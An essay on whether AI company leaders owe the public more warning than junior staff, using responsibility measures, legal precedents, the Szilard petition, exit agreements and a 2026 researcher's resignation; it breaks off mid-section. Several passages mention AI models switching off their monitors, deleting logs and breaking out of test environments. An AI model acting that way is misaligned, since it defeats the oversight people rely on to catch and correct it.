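Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote was decisive, but it seems wrong to conclude that no voter helped cause the result. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice became decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the winner, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5, each of the six winning votes would have been decisive, and those voters would each score 1. Anyone whose choice was not a cause scores 0.

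Suppose a training run cannot start without Hallam's approval. Hallam's refusal alone would stop it, so *k* is 0 and Hallam scores 1. Twenty engineers have agreed to operate the run, and any one of them could do it alone. One engineer's refusal would stop the run only if the other 19 refused too, so *k* is 19 and each engineer scores 1/20.

Authority is often less clear-cut than this. If the board would approve the run over Hallam's objection, stopping it would require the board to change its mind as well, and Hallam's score falls to 1/2. Iqbal, the chief scientist, has influence but no veto. Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame* as the average of a person's scores across the situations that person considers possible, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. If Iqbal thinks there is a 30% chance that Hallam would cancel the run on Iqbal's advice and a 70% chance that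 Hallam would go ahead regardless, Iqbal's degree of blame for keeping quiet is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, or 0.3. The average can also be based on what a person *ought* to have believed, as a court might do for a doctor who never checked a patient's blood pressure. Leaving an awkward memo unread would then not reduce Hallam's degree of blame.

The scores depend on how one describes the case. If one engineer starts the run while 19 wait in reserve, that engineer can score 1 under the definition, because the other 19 did nothing. To get back to 1/20, one has to rule out the possibility that willing reserves would stay idle after the first engineer refused. That seems reasonable for staff whom the company can swap at will. The scores also depend on which outcome one considers. Hallam scores 1 for this company's run, but if five companies are able and willing to train such a model, Hallam scores only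 1/5 for the outcome that somebody trains one. Leaders who say that their rivals would build such a model anyway rely on the smaller figure.

The scores do not have to add up to a fixed total. In an election decided 6–5, each of the six majority voters can score 1, so Hallam's score does not reduce the engineers' scores. A high score also does not require high rank. If nobody else would have checked the 60 empty logs, Moss scores 1 for discovering that the model had deleted them.

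Chockler and Halpern deliberately left people's intentions and alternatives out of their measure. They note that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly also requires considering what else he could have done. An engineer who begged Hallam to cancel the run and then operated it scores the same 1/20 as one who never thought about it. Hallam's score, 20 times an engineer's, means that Hallam's choice makes more difference, not that Hallam must give up 20 times as much to warn the public. Whether people whose choices make more difference owe more to everyone affected is a moral question, and the law has sometimes required more of them.

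### Three legal models

In *United States v. Park* (1975) the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Park about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. The next year its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse. When they returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but they still found food that rodents had contaminated. The company pleaded guilty. Park did not, saying that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive than they were already doing. The prosecution pointed out that largely the same subordinates had been in charge in Philadelphia.

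A jury convicted Park on all five counts, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and that he failed to do so, but they did not have to prove that he knew about the rodents. The majority held that people with such authority must look for violations and remedy them and, above all, must set up measures to prevent them. It called these requirements demanding, "and perhaps onerous", but no more than the public may expect of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health. An officer who was "powerless" to prevent the violation could raise that as a defence.

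A green tick on a slide would not have helped Hallam much under the *Park* rule. But that rule comes from a statute about food and drugs, and the judge fined Park only $50 on each count. It also covers anyone in a company with enough responsibility and power over the violation, not just chief executives. Park's duty was to keep the food clean, and nobody prosecuted him for failing to tell shoppers about the rats.

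Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, deals with much graver harms. It makes a military commander criminally responsible for war crimes and other treaty crimes committed by forces under the commander's effective control, if the commander knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. A civilian superior is responsible only if he or she knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. As a civilian, Hallam could therefore avoid liability for mere carelessness, but not for deliberately ignoring clear reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stresses that command responsibility is not strict liability, and the law requires only steps within the superior's power.

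One measure Article 28 mentions is submitting the matter to the competent authorities. This comes closer to warning than anything in *Park*, although it means reporting crimes to people who can investigate them. Training an AI model is not a crime under the treaty, so the article is useful here only as an analogy. Article 28 makes superiors answer for more, but Article 33 of the same treaty does not let their subordinates off. A superior's order excuses a subordinate only if the subordinate had a legal obligation to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

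The Delaware courts, which hear many disputes about how American companies are run, ruled in January 2023 that corporate officers have a duty of oversight. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, who was head of human resources at McDonald's from 2015 until the company dismissed him in 2019. Suing on the company's behalf, they alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Fairhurst argued that Delaware law gave only directors a duty of oversight. Vice Chancellor Laster (2023) rejected that argument in *In re McDonald’s Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, ruling that officers must make a good-faith effort to set up systems that bring them the information they need, and must either deal with "red flags" or report them upward.

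Laster graded the duty by position. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company, while the head of a department is generally responsible only for that department, although an especially egregious red flag might oblige an officer to speak up about someone else's. That fits the view that Hallam has a wider duty to find out than Moss does. But an officer breaches the duty only by acting in bad faith, for instance by consciously ignoring a red flag, so a merely incompetent executive would probably not breach it. No trial decided whether Fairhurst had acted in bad faith. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the whole lawsuit on 1 March 2023. Demand futility is a procedural ground, because shareholders must normally ask the board to bring such a case before they bring it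 themselves.

In all three of these models, judges or treaty drafters gave people greater duties because of their power to prevent a harm, and required nothing beyond that power. None of the models creates a duty to warn the public about AI. Park had to keep food clean, commanders have to control their troops, and a Delaware officer has to report to people inside the company.

### Stopping a danger and warning of it

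A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that authority has anything to do with warning. On this view, Hallam's authority creates a duty to act. If a training run is too dangerous and Hallam can cancel it, Hallam should do so, and talking about the danger is a poor substitute.

The sceptic is right that acting comes first. If Hallam cancels the run and nobody else can restart it, there is nothing left to warn about. But if Hallam goes ahead, rightly or wrongly, Hallam is like the owner of a quarry beside a public footpath. The owner may have good reasons for blasting, but must still sound a siren first, even if that means losing a morning's work, because the owner chose to put the walkers in danger. A stranger who happened to see the fuse burning might not have to give up so much to warn them. The labourer who drilled the holes should shout if the siren fails, and has a duty somewhere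 in between, having helped to create the danger without being able to call off the blast.

Hallam also controls the schedule and Moss does not, which matters because a warning has to come in time. Hallam can announce what the company plans to train, then hold the run for three months while legislators and independent scientists respond. Moss has to fit any warning into the schedule Hallam has set. If Moss learns on Wednesday that a release is due on Friday, even an honest and clear warning may come too late to help anyone.

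Hallam's power to act also has limits. Cancelling one company's run does not stop a similar run at a rival, where Hallam can only warn and persuade. So even a chief executive who has done everything possible inside the company may still have something to tell the public.

### Shareholders and secrets

Executives also have duties to the company's owners. According to Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers* (2023), officers owe stockholders the duty of oversight that Laster recognised. If Hallam tells the world that the company's product might kill everyone, customers may leave and the shares may fall. One could argue that Hallam has no right to risk other people's money in this way.

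The shareholders could not rightly have kept the secret themselves, which weakens this objection. Suppose ten people own and run a chemical works and learn that a tank may burst and poison the town. They must tell the town. If they hire a manager the next day, they can't permit the manager to keep quiet, because they had no right to keep quiet themselves. Shareholders can ask Hallam to put their interests ahead of Hallam's own, but not to put their profits ahead of the lives of people who never agreed to the risk, and in the case of extinction the shareholders would die too.

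The legal conflict is also smaller than it looks. Under Laster's ruling, officers can be held liable for ignoring a danger sign, but the ruling does not require them to hide one from the public. Delaware law presumes that officers act in good faith, so it would be hard to show that an executive who gave an honest warning had been disloyal. Some companies, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Because of the duty to shareholders, Hallam should normally tell the board first, so that it has a chance to remove the danger. But if the board refuses to act, Hallam has still not warned the people at risk.

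Confidentiality is a better excuse for Moss than for Hallam. A company can release its own secrets, and Hallam usually decides whether it will. Moss has signed a promise to keep those secrets, can't waive it, and may have to rely on whistleblower laws for protection. Even Hallam may not disclose some things, such as customers' data or information that a government has classified, but a warning seldom needs to include them. Hallam doesn't have to publish a model's code to tell the public that the model learned to switch off its monitor and delete the record.

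### Los Alamos, July 1945

Leaders can also affect whether other people's warnings get out. Three weeks after the Franck committee delivered its report, the physicist Leo Szilard, who worked at the same Chicago laboratory, drafted a petition asking President Truman, on moral grounds, not to use the atomic bomb against Japan. He sent copies to colleagues at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and at Los Alamos. In his cover letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*; Szilard, 1945), he reminded them that people widely condemned Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis, and argued that the scientists would have much less excuse for staying silent. On 17 July he and 69 others in Chicago signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945).

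Many people at Oak Ridge were willing to sign the petition before the military authorities stopped it, according to the Nuclear Museum. The authorities argued that it was a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller meant to collect signatures but first asked the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. Teller later told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it, saying that scientists had "no business to meddle in political pressure of that kind" and knew too little about it. Teller was ashamed of having listened. The petition never gained support at Los Alamos.

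The only evidence here for what Oppenheimer said is Teller's recollection many years later. Teller was not a neutral witness, since he had testified against Oppenheimer at a security hearing in 1954, and his account gives him a convenient excuse. But Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, also reports that Oppenheimer opposed the petition. Mitchell adds that General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, delayed the petition until the bombs were ready to use, that it may never have reached Truman, and that it stayed classified until the early 1960s.

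If Teller's account is accurate, Oppenheimer advised him against the petition but did not forbid it, and a leader is surely allowed to tell a colleague that a petition is a bad idea. But this was worse than ordinary advice, partly because Oppenheimer ran the laboratory, so his disapproval would have been hard to ignore even if he never threatened anyone. He also did not follow the advice himself. If scientists knew too little to give political advice, he should not have been giving it either, yet he sat on the panel of scientists that advised the Interim Committee, and in June that panel had told the government it saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly.

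The petition might well have failed even with many signatures from Los Alamos. Still, Oppenheimer's conversation affected it much more than a single signature would have, because it kept the petition from a whole laboratory whose staff might have signed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to admit that it existed. Willison (2024) reproduced the passage explaining the penalty on his blog. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. For many employees, this stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

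The next day Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his apology, including the words "i did not know this was happening and i should have." In a second article, Piper reported that Altman's signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI broad powers over employees' equity. A signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. But on Thompson's account, whether he had read it matters little, because a chief executive is negligent not to know how the company treats people who leave when the terms concern their whole savings and their freedom to speak, as Altman more or less conceded.

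The clause could have done harm even though OpenAI never used it, because a threat that deters people doesn't need to be carried out. An employee deciding whether to publish a criticism would have seen what the contract allowed, and could not have known that the company would never enforce it.

OpenAI changed course within a week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also told current staff about the change. It released most former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, but anyone still under the old terms could not have complained about it in public.

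It is harder to tell what the frontier companies ask departing staff to sign now, because companies rarely publish their exit agreements and terms like OpenAI's old ones would stop a former employee from mentioning them. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, felt able to attack both in September 2026, but he might have had no such agreement, or he might have decided to accept the consequences of breaking one. Nearly a quarter of the employees who had called for slower development by late July did so anonymously, but they could have had many reasons besides a contract. The companies could settle the question by publishing their standard exit terms.

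### A duty not to suppress warnings

A leader who silences the staff may deprive the public of every warning, not just the leader's own. Suppose 50 employees know about a serious danger and each has a 5% chance of speaking out in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them speaks is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If a harsh exit agreement cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance that anyone speaks falls to about 22%. These figures are invented, and in reality one person's example may encourage others, but a clause that hardly anyone notices can keep a danger secret even when dozens of people know about it.

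Silencing someone is also a different kind of wrong from keeping quiet. At the broken bridge, a walker who can't be bothered to wave has failed to help the driver. A second walker who drags away someone trying to wave has blocked help that was on its way, and most people would judge that more harshly. The usual excuses for silence, that speaking out is frightening or expensive, don't apply to this second walker, because leaving other people alone takes no courage. So the duty not to suppress warnings should be stricter than the duty to warn, and only a very good reason could outweigh it.

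A leader's duty not to silence staff also doesn't depend on whether the leader believes their warning. Novak, the chief executive who thinks the risk is negligible, might be wrong, and the staff who disagree are best placed to show it. If Novak gags them, the public loses its best chance of finding out. Novak is free to answer them in public instead, as forcefully as the evidence allows.

Hallam may legitimately forbid employees to publish instructions for making a weapon, the company's source code or a colleague's medical records. These limits cover particular information, and an employee can respect them while still telling people that the company's safety tests are failing. A promise never to criticise the company is much broader, because it covers opinions and facts that are already public. It also protects the company's reputation even when the criticism is true. Hallam has no good reason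 to demand such a promise about matters of public safety, least of all by threatening to take back what people have already earned.

A leader must therefore do more than avoid threatening people. Hallam should read the exit agreements, remove the clauses that punish honest warnings, and tell current and former staff in writing that they are free to speak. Moss can't do any of this. A team lead can silence a few people, and a chief scientist can perhaps silence a whole department, so the duty grows with the number of people whose speech a person controls.

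Some restrictions may remain even after that, because an employee who is unsure whether a fact is a trade secret may keep quiet to be safe. If Hallam's rules keep 50 people from telling the public what they know about a danger, Hallam must do some of the warning for them, just as a hotel manager who locks away the guests' phones must ring the fire brigade when the building catches fire.

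## Being heard and being believed

Even at a company where everyone may speak freely, Hallam would get a better hearing than Moss. If Hallam told a newspaper that AI might kill everyone, the story would probably be on the next day's front page, while Moss might never hear back from the reporter. Hallam has a bigger platform, which combines *reach* (the number of people who hear a speaker) and *credibility* (how far those people believe what they hear).

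A crude way to combine reach and credibility is to multiply them. If Hallam reaches 10 million people and 5% of them believe the warning, Hallam has convinced 500,000. A retired scientist who reaches a million people and convinces 60% of them has convinced 600,000. Moss, with 400 followers, can convince at most 400. These figures are invented, and they leave out who is listening, although one senator may matter more than a thousand other readers. But they show that a famous speaker whom few people trust may achieve less than a trusted one with a smaller audience.

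### Why a louder voice might owe more

Lackey (2018) argues in *The Duty to Object* that people whose words have more influence have a greater duty to speak. She discusses replies to false or harmful statements, such as a rumour at a party that a colleague is a plagiarist. She assumes that people must prevent serious harm to others when they can do so with little sacrifice, and she counts false belief as a harm. How much one guest must do depends on what the others do, because nobody needs to correct a rumour that someone else has already refuted. She also treats the ability to object effectively as limited, like money, because people stop listening to someone who objects to everything. She concludes that the duty belongs to the group, and that members with more knowledge, authority and credibility must take a larger share of it, much as the rich owe more to charity.

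Lackey's main example of social position is a sexist remark at work. A tenured, white, male professor may have a greater duty to object to it than a black, female, junior colleague, because people are more likely to listen to him and because he risks much less. His influence lets him do more good by speaking, which raises *k*, the largest loss he must be ready to accept. His security only lowers *c*, the loss he would actually suffer. So if Hallam's platform is larger than Moss's, Hallam's duty can be more stringent even when both would lose the same amount by speaking.

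Lackey cites a 2016 experiment by Kevin Munger as evidence that status matters. Munger used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke people for racist harassment, varying how many followers each account had and whether it seemed to belong to a white man or a black man. People significantly reduced their use of racist slurs when the rebuke seemed to come from a white man with many followers. The result may not carry over to AI, because shaming someone into better behaviour is different from convincing them of an unfamiliar danger.

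*Responsibility for Silence* (Ayala-Lopez and Vasilyeva, 2016) asks what a silent person is responsible for. *Counterspeech* (Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson, 2023), a survey, cites it for the point that failing to confront harmful speech can sometimes act as tacit support for it, and so add to the harm. On its own, this point supports a duty shared by everyone present, which is how the survey uses it. The survey separately lists the view that the burden should fall on people with "special discursive influence", such as celebrities and university leaders. But the two ideas can be combined, because if silence can lend support, an influential person's silence probably lends more.

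The reason for someone's silence also matters. In *Silence and Objecting* (2018), Lackey criticises the leading account of what listeners may infer from silence because it overlooks people whom society systematically marginalises. Someone who can't safely object may disagree and still say nothing. So if a company spokesman announces that the safety tests are excellent, the public can infer very little from Moss's silence. Hallam, however, could contradict the spokesman at any time, so people may reasonably take Hallam's silence as agreement.

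Lackey's argument doesn't automatically cover warnings, because a warning need not be a reply to anybody. I think most of it still applies, since she bases much of the duty to object on preventing harm, which is also the purpose of a warning. But a large platform increases a person's duty to warn only if they already have something to tell. A footballer with 100 million followers has a far bigger audience than Iqbal, the chief scientist, but has no duty to warn about safety tests he has never heard of.

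### Coxon's thread

Coxon had very little standing when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. In seven posts on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. Coxon also said that researchers saw the hazards but carried on because a competitor would otherwise move faster, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable.

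In his third post, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post.

By the next evening his opening post had more than 115 million views on X, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the figure at 169 million by 13 September. One person can view a post several times, so the number of people was smaller, but most chief executives never get an audience that large.

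People soon disputed how much he could have seen. Coxon had written that he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic together, which Fortune turned into a headline about three years "at the lab". He told Mills he had been at Anthropic for four months. paddo repeats a report that he joined in July, which would mean he was there for about ten weeks at most, and says some critics put it at six weeks. Four months fits better with his statement that he left two months before his first shares would have vested, since they vest after six months. Coxon's own sentence was accurate but easy to misread, and someone with an audience that size has a good reason to correct a misreading quickly, as he did in the interview the next day.

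Coxon's short stay at Anthropic weakens some of his claims more than others. A few months of conversations, after a longer period at OpenAI, is enough to learn that one's colleagues are frightened, but not to learn much about how Anthropic behaves when safety and speed conflict. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. This seems inconsistent with his claim that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he meant that racing was itself irresponsible, as he probably did.

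### Whether the replies made it news

Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied within 90 minutes of the third post. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%. Anna Wang, another Anthropic employee, said the fear was common among colleagues there and at Google DeepMind. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Zeteo collected these replies and asked what had taken the staff so long.

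paddo argues that such replies explain the size of the audience. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 with a similar complaint, and his announcement reached about 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million. In paddo's view the message had hardly changed, but this time people inside the companies publicly agreed with it.

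The comparison with Leike shows that seniority does not determine reach, since he was far more senior than Coxon and got about one twenty-eighth of the views. It is weaker evidence that the replies made Coxon's thread spread. AI had advanced a great deal since 2024, and over the summer both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. Coxon had also prepared for the thread's release. paddo notes that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts that write about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. The thread might have spread widely even if Hubinger had not replied.

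The replies probably did more for Coxon's credibility than for his reach. His third post made a claim about other people's minds. Moss could prove that a model had deleted its logs by publishing the logs, but no document would prove that a company's senior staff are afraid, so only they could confirm it. When Zeteo gathered the posts on 10 September, Hubinger's reply confirming the claim had 40.2 million views, compared with 24.1 million for the post he was answering. Stanciuc even described Hubinger as a "serving executive", although Hubinger leads a research team. Fortune reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who was planning a bill to pause AI development, cited what "the very people building this technology" admitted.

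A junior researcher can reach an enormous audience but can't count on it. Three employees resigned with roughly the same warning and got about 1 million, 6 million and 169 million views. Before posting, Moss would have to expect something near the bottom of that range, or far below it, because most resignations never make the news. Hallam can expect a large audience every time. A duty has to depend on what people can reasonably expect when they decide whether to speak, so Coxon's success doesn't show that Moss's platform equals Hallam's.

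Some readers also overestimated how much the replies confirmed. The replies are good evidence that many people at these companies are afraid, but weaker evidence that their fear is justified. Colleagues who read the same papers and eat lunch together do not form their opinions independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence of danger than agreement among independent witnesses would be. Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate that was not based on any measurement.

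### The duty to confirm or correct

The case suggests an easily overlooked duty to confirm a true warning that someone else has made. Suppose Moss writes publicly that senior staff think there is a one in ten chance of extinction, and the post reaches 10 million people. Perhaps 10% of them, or a million people, believe it. If Iqbal then replies "this is true, and I am one of them", belief might rise to 40%, which would mean Iqbal had convinced another 3 million people. The reply would not require a press conference, and it would reveal little that Moss had not.

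When someone has made a serious public claim about a danger, anyone who knows whether it is true has a *duty to confirm or correct* it by saying which parts are right and which are wrong. The duty falls most heavily on people whose word would settle the matter, including those the claim is about. If Moss has said that the company's leaders are afraid, the claim is about Hallam, and Hallam's word would settle it.

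Colleagues' silence can also harm the person who spoke. Lackey describes a woman who is the only person in her department to report that a colleague has harassed a student. Her reputation may suffer, while the colleagues who say nothing may come to seem more trustworthy, because outsiders assume they are standing by someone falsely accused. If Moss's colleagues say nothing, the public may similarly conclude that Moss is a crank. Lackey adds that the more a belief resists evidence, the more people need to speak against it. Many people assume warnings from AI companies are advertising, so one confirmation may not be enough.

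Later confirmations may depend on the first few. Imagine ten researchers who share a fear. One will post about it even if nobody else has, one will post after a single colleague has, one after two colleagues, and so on up to nine. If the first person posts, all ten eventually will. But if the researcher who was waiting for just one colleague is on holiday, only the first will post. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, in which people voice a view they had kept to themselves once they see others doing it. A chief executive's reply would probably do more than one colleague's to start such a cascade, because it shows staff that agreeing is safe.

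Leaders may have this duty even when they know less than their staff. Lackey gives the example of a university president, whom people expect to comment on a distorted account of a campus incident even if nearly everyone at the university has already disputed it. The duty comes from the president's position, so it applies even if the president didn't see the incident or read all the documents. If Moss says a model switched off its monitor and Hallam has never heard of it, Hallam can't honestly confirm it that afternoon, but should say the company is checking and then publish the answer.

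Company leaders did less than Hubinger to confirm what Coxon had said. According to paddo, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution." That is compatible with Coxon's claim about private fears but doesn't confirm it. Anthropic said in an official statement that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. On 13 September, the day after publishing his essay on slowing down, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". This was real confirmation from a chief executive, but it would have been more useful if he had said which of Coxon's claims he rejected.

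Partial corrections can mislead too. In another of Lackey's examples, two witnesses know that neither of two murder suspects is the man they saw running away. If a witness clears only the first suspect, the police may reasonably take this as evidence against the second. Likewise, if Moss makes two claims about the company and Hallam denies only one, readers will tend to believe the other, so Hallam should say whether it is true.

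Lackey's point about limited voice helps explain why a chief executive need not answer every claim on the internet, which would leave time for nothing else. Hallam may ignore a rumour with 50 readers, or a claim that others have already settled. But Hallam should not ignore a claim that the company's own leaders expect a one in ten chance of catastrophe, because the stakes are enormous and hardly anyone else can settle it.

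A more serious problem is that leaders who only ever have to confirm can wait for a junior to take the first risk. Moss then has to resign or face an angry manager before Hallam says anything. Lackey observes that people generally disapprove when the powerful stay silent and leave the vulnerable to do all the talking. That supports giving Hallam a duty to speak first, and a duty to confirm as a fallback if Hallam doesn't. But juniors should still speak sometimes. Lackey also says that junior scholars need chances to object, because objecting builds the reputation that makes people listen to them later.

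### Private fears and public wording

Coxon's remark about softened phrasing raises a question of candour. Suppose Hallam tells friends at dinner that there is a one in ten chance of everyone dying, and tells a journalist the next morning that AI "poses serious risks that we take seriously". Both statements may be sincere, but someone who hears only the second can't tell whether Hallam means one in ten or one in ten thousand, and might reasonably respond very differently to each.

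A doctor who tells a colleague that a scan almost certainly shows cancer may use gentler words with the patient, but the patient must still leave knowing that it is probably cancer. If the doctor mentions only "some shadows we'd like to keep an eye on", and the patient therefore puts off treatment, the doctor has failed to warn. A public warning can be softer in tone than the private version, unless people who heard it would think the danger much smaller than people who heard the private version would.

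In *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, Donohue supports this test by arguing that people owe one another reasonable care over the beliefs that their conduct, including their omissions, produces. This duty covers only mistakes that the speaker could reasonably have been expected to foresee. A chief executive with a press office can easily foresee that readers will take a bland sentence as a sign of mild concern. Donohue also gives the case of a board member who knows that his corporation is doing serious wrong and tells neither his fellow directors, nor regulators, nor the press. Donohue considers him complicit even if speaking up would have changed nothing, because his role obliged him to speak.

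Leaders might defend softer wording by saying that people exaggerate among friends, so the dinner-table figure may be a mood rather than a considered estimate. That is a fair reply only if Hallam would give a lower figure after a week's thought. Hallam might also say that nobody knows the probability, and that a bare number would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Hallam could address this by stating the doubt along with the number. A leader who has no number can admit that and still say how worried they are, much as Wolfe did.

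The best defence of softening a warning is that alarming language may not work. A minister who hears "everyone could die" may decide that the speaker is a fanatic and stop taking calls, whereas "we can't yet reliably control these systems" may lead to a second meeting. Milder language could therefore help the speaker be believed, which matters because a warning that nobody believes protects nobody. But this only justifies starting with the milder sentence. If Hallam uses it to get the second meeting, Hallam should give the real estimate at that meeting. An executive who has softened the message for three years and never reached the frightening part is no longer preparing the audience to hear it.

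It isn't certain that many leaders soften their fears in public. Coxon named nobody, and his colleagues' replies confirmed the fear much more clearly than they confirmed the softening. Some leaders, including Amodei, had already been blunt in public. Still, Zeteo had a point when it complained that the staff seemed to have been holding back what they knew. If the fear was as common as Wang said, the public should have learned of it without anyone having to resign.

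### When the speaker is selling something

Executives are widely heard, but the public has an obvious reason to distrust them. Fortune notes that sceptics see the companies' talk of a threat to humanity as part of an effort to make their products seem all-powerful. Hallam may therefore reach a wide audience but convince few of them. People may trust an engineer like Moss, who seems to have no reason to exaggerate, but they have to hear Moss first.

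Hallam could try to use this distrust as an excuse, arguing that there is no point in giving a warning nobody would believe. Philosophers disagree about whether people can have a duty to speak when speaking is unlikely to work. Cepollaro and colleagues quote Jeffrey Howard, who asks how anyone can be obliged to speak against harmful speech when doing so is "overwhelmingly likely to be ineffective". Lackey holds that a person may have to object even when the listeners' minds are made up, simply to put the dissent on record.

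I don't think Hallam can use the excuse on either view, because Hallam can do something about the disbelief. A listener who suspects a sales pitch will discount "our models are terrifyingly powerful", since a salesman would say that too. The same listener has much less reason to discount the test logs, the name of an outside scientist who has checked them, or a list of the safety tests the company failed. Low credibility changes what Hallam has to say and makes the warning more work. It removes the duty only if no evidence Hallam could offer would persuade anybody, which is hard to believe when Hallam controls all the company's records.

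Another way to become more credible is to leave the company. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Listeners might still think he was wrong, but they could no longer suspect him of speaking for an employer. He also kept his audience, because his fame came from his research, not his job. According to Zeteo, he told BBC Newsnight the day after Coxon's posts that a 10% chance of human extinction was a reasonable estimate.

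Few people could copy Coxon. Moss would lose the job and probably gain no audience. Coxon did gain one, but it may not last, since reporters have less reason each year to call a former employee. Hallam would keep some fame after resigning and might be believed more readily, but would lose the power to stop a training run. The next chief executive might be Novak, who thinks the risk is negligible.

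Cepollaro and colleagues point out that different people have authority in different fields, and that in a highly polarised society there may be nobody whom the whole public believes. A minister may listen to Hallam because Hallam runs a large company, and a trade unionist may distrust Hallam for the same reason but believe Moss. Hallam's platform is therefore a reason both to speak and to let others be heard, for instance by bringing Moss to the hearing and letting the senators ask Moss about the logs.

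## Personal gain, conflict of interest and the cost of speaking

Many people distrust Hallam for making money from AI, and many would also say that this gives Hallam a greater duty to warn. People tend to mix up three separate claims about profit and duty. The first is that, in fairness, whoever gains most from exposing others to a risk owes those people more. The second is that profit biases judgment, so people who profit from a risk must tell the public what they stand to gain. The third is that speaking out hurts the rich less, so the public can ask them to give up more.

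### What leaders and staff stand to gain

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest share offering on record. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders, including Amodei, holds about $20 billion on paper and sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. Together they own a minority of the company but control 50.1% of the shareholder votes. All seven have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, though the pledges are not legally binding.

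The staff are rich too. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held stock worth about $232 billion at the offering price, an average of roughly $44 million each. Early hires pull that average up. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire, that up to 2,800 have more than $10 million, and that 600 have more than $100 million. If so, a typical employee has about $10 million or less. Most of this wealth is still in stock, because staff other than the founders could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day, and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

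OpenAI is further from a listing. It filed confidential IPO paperwork in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but in September Altman ruled out going public in 2026. His reason, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026), was that he wanted to put safety and alignment first. By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

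### Profiting from a risk to others

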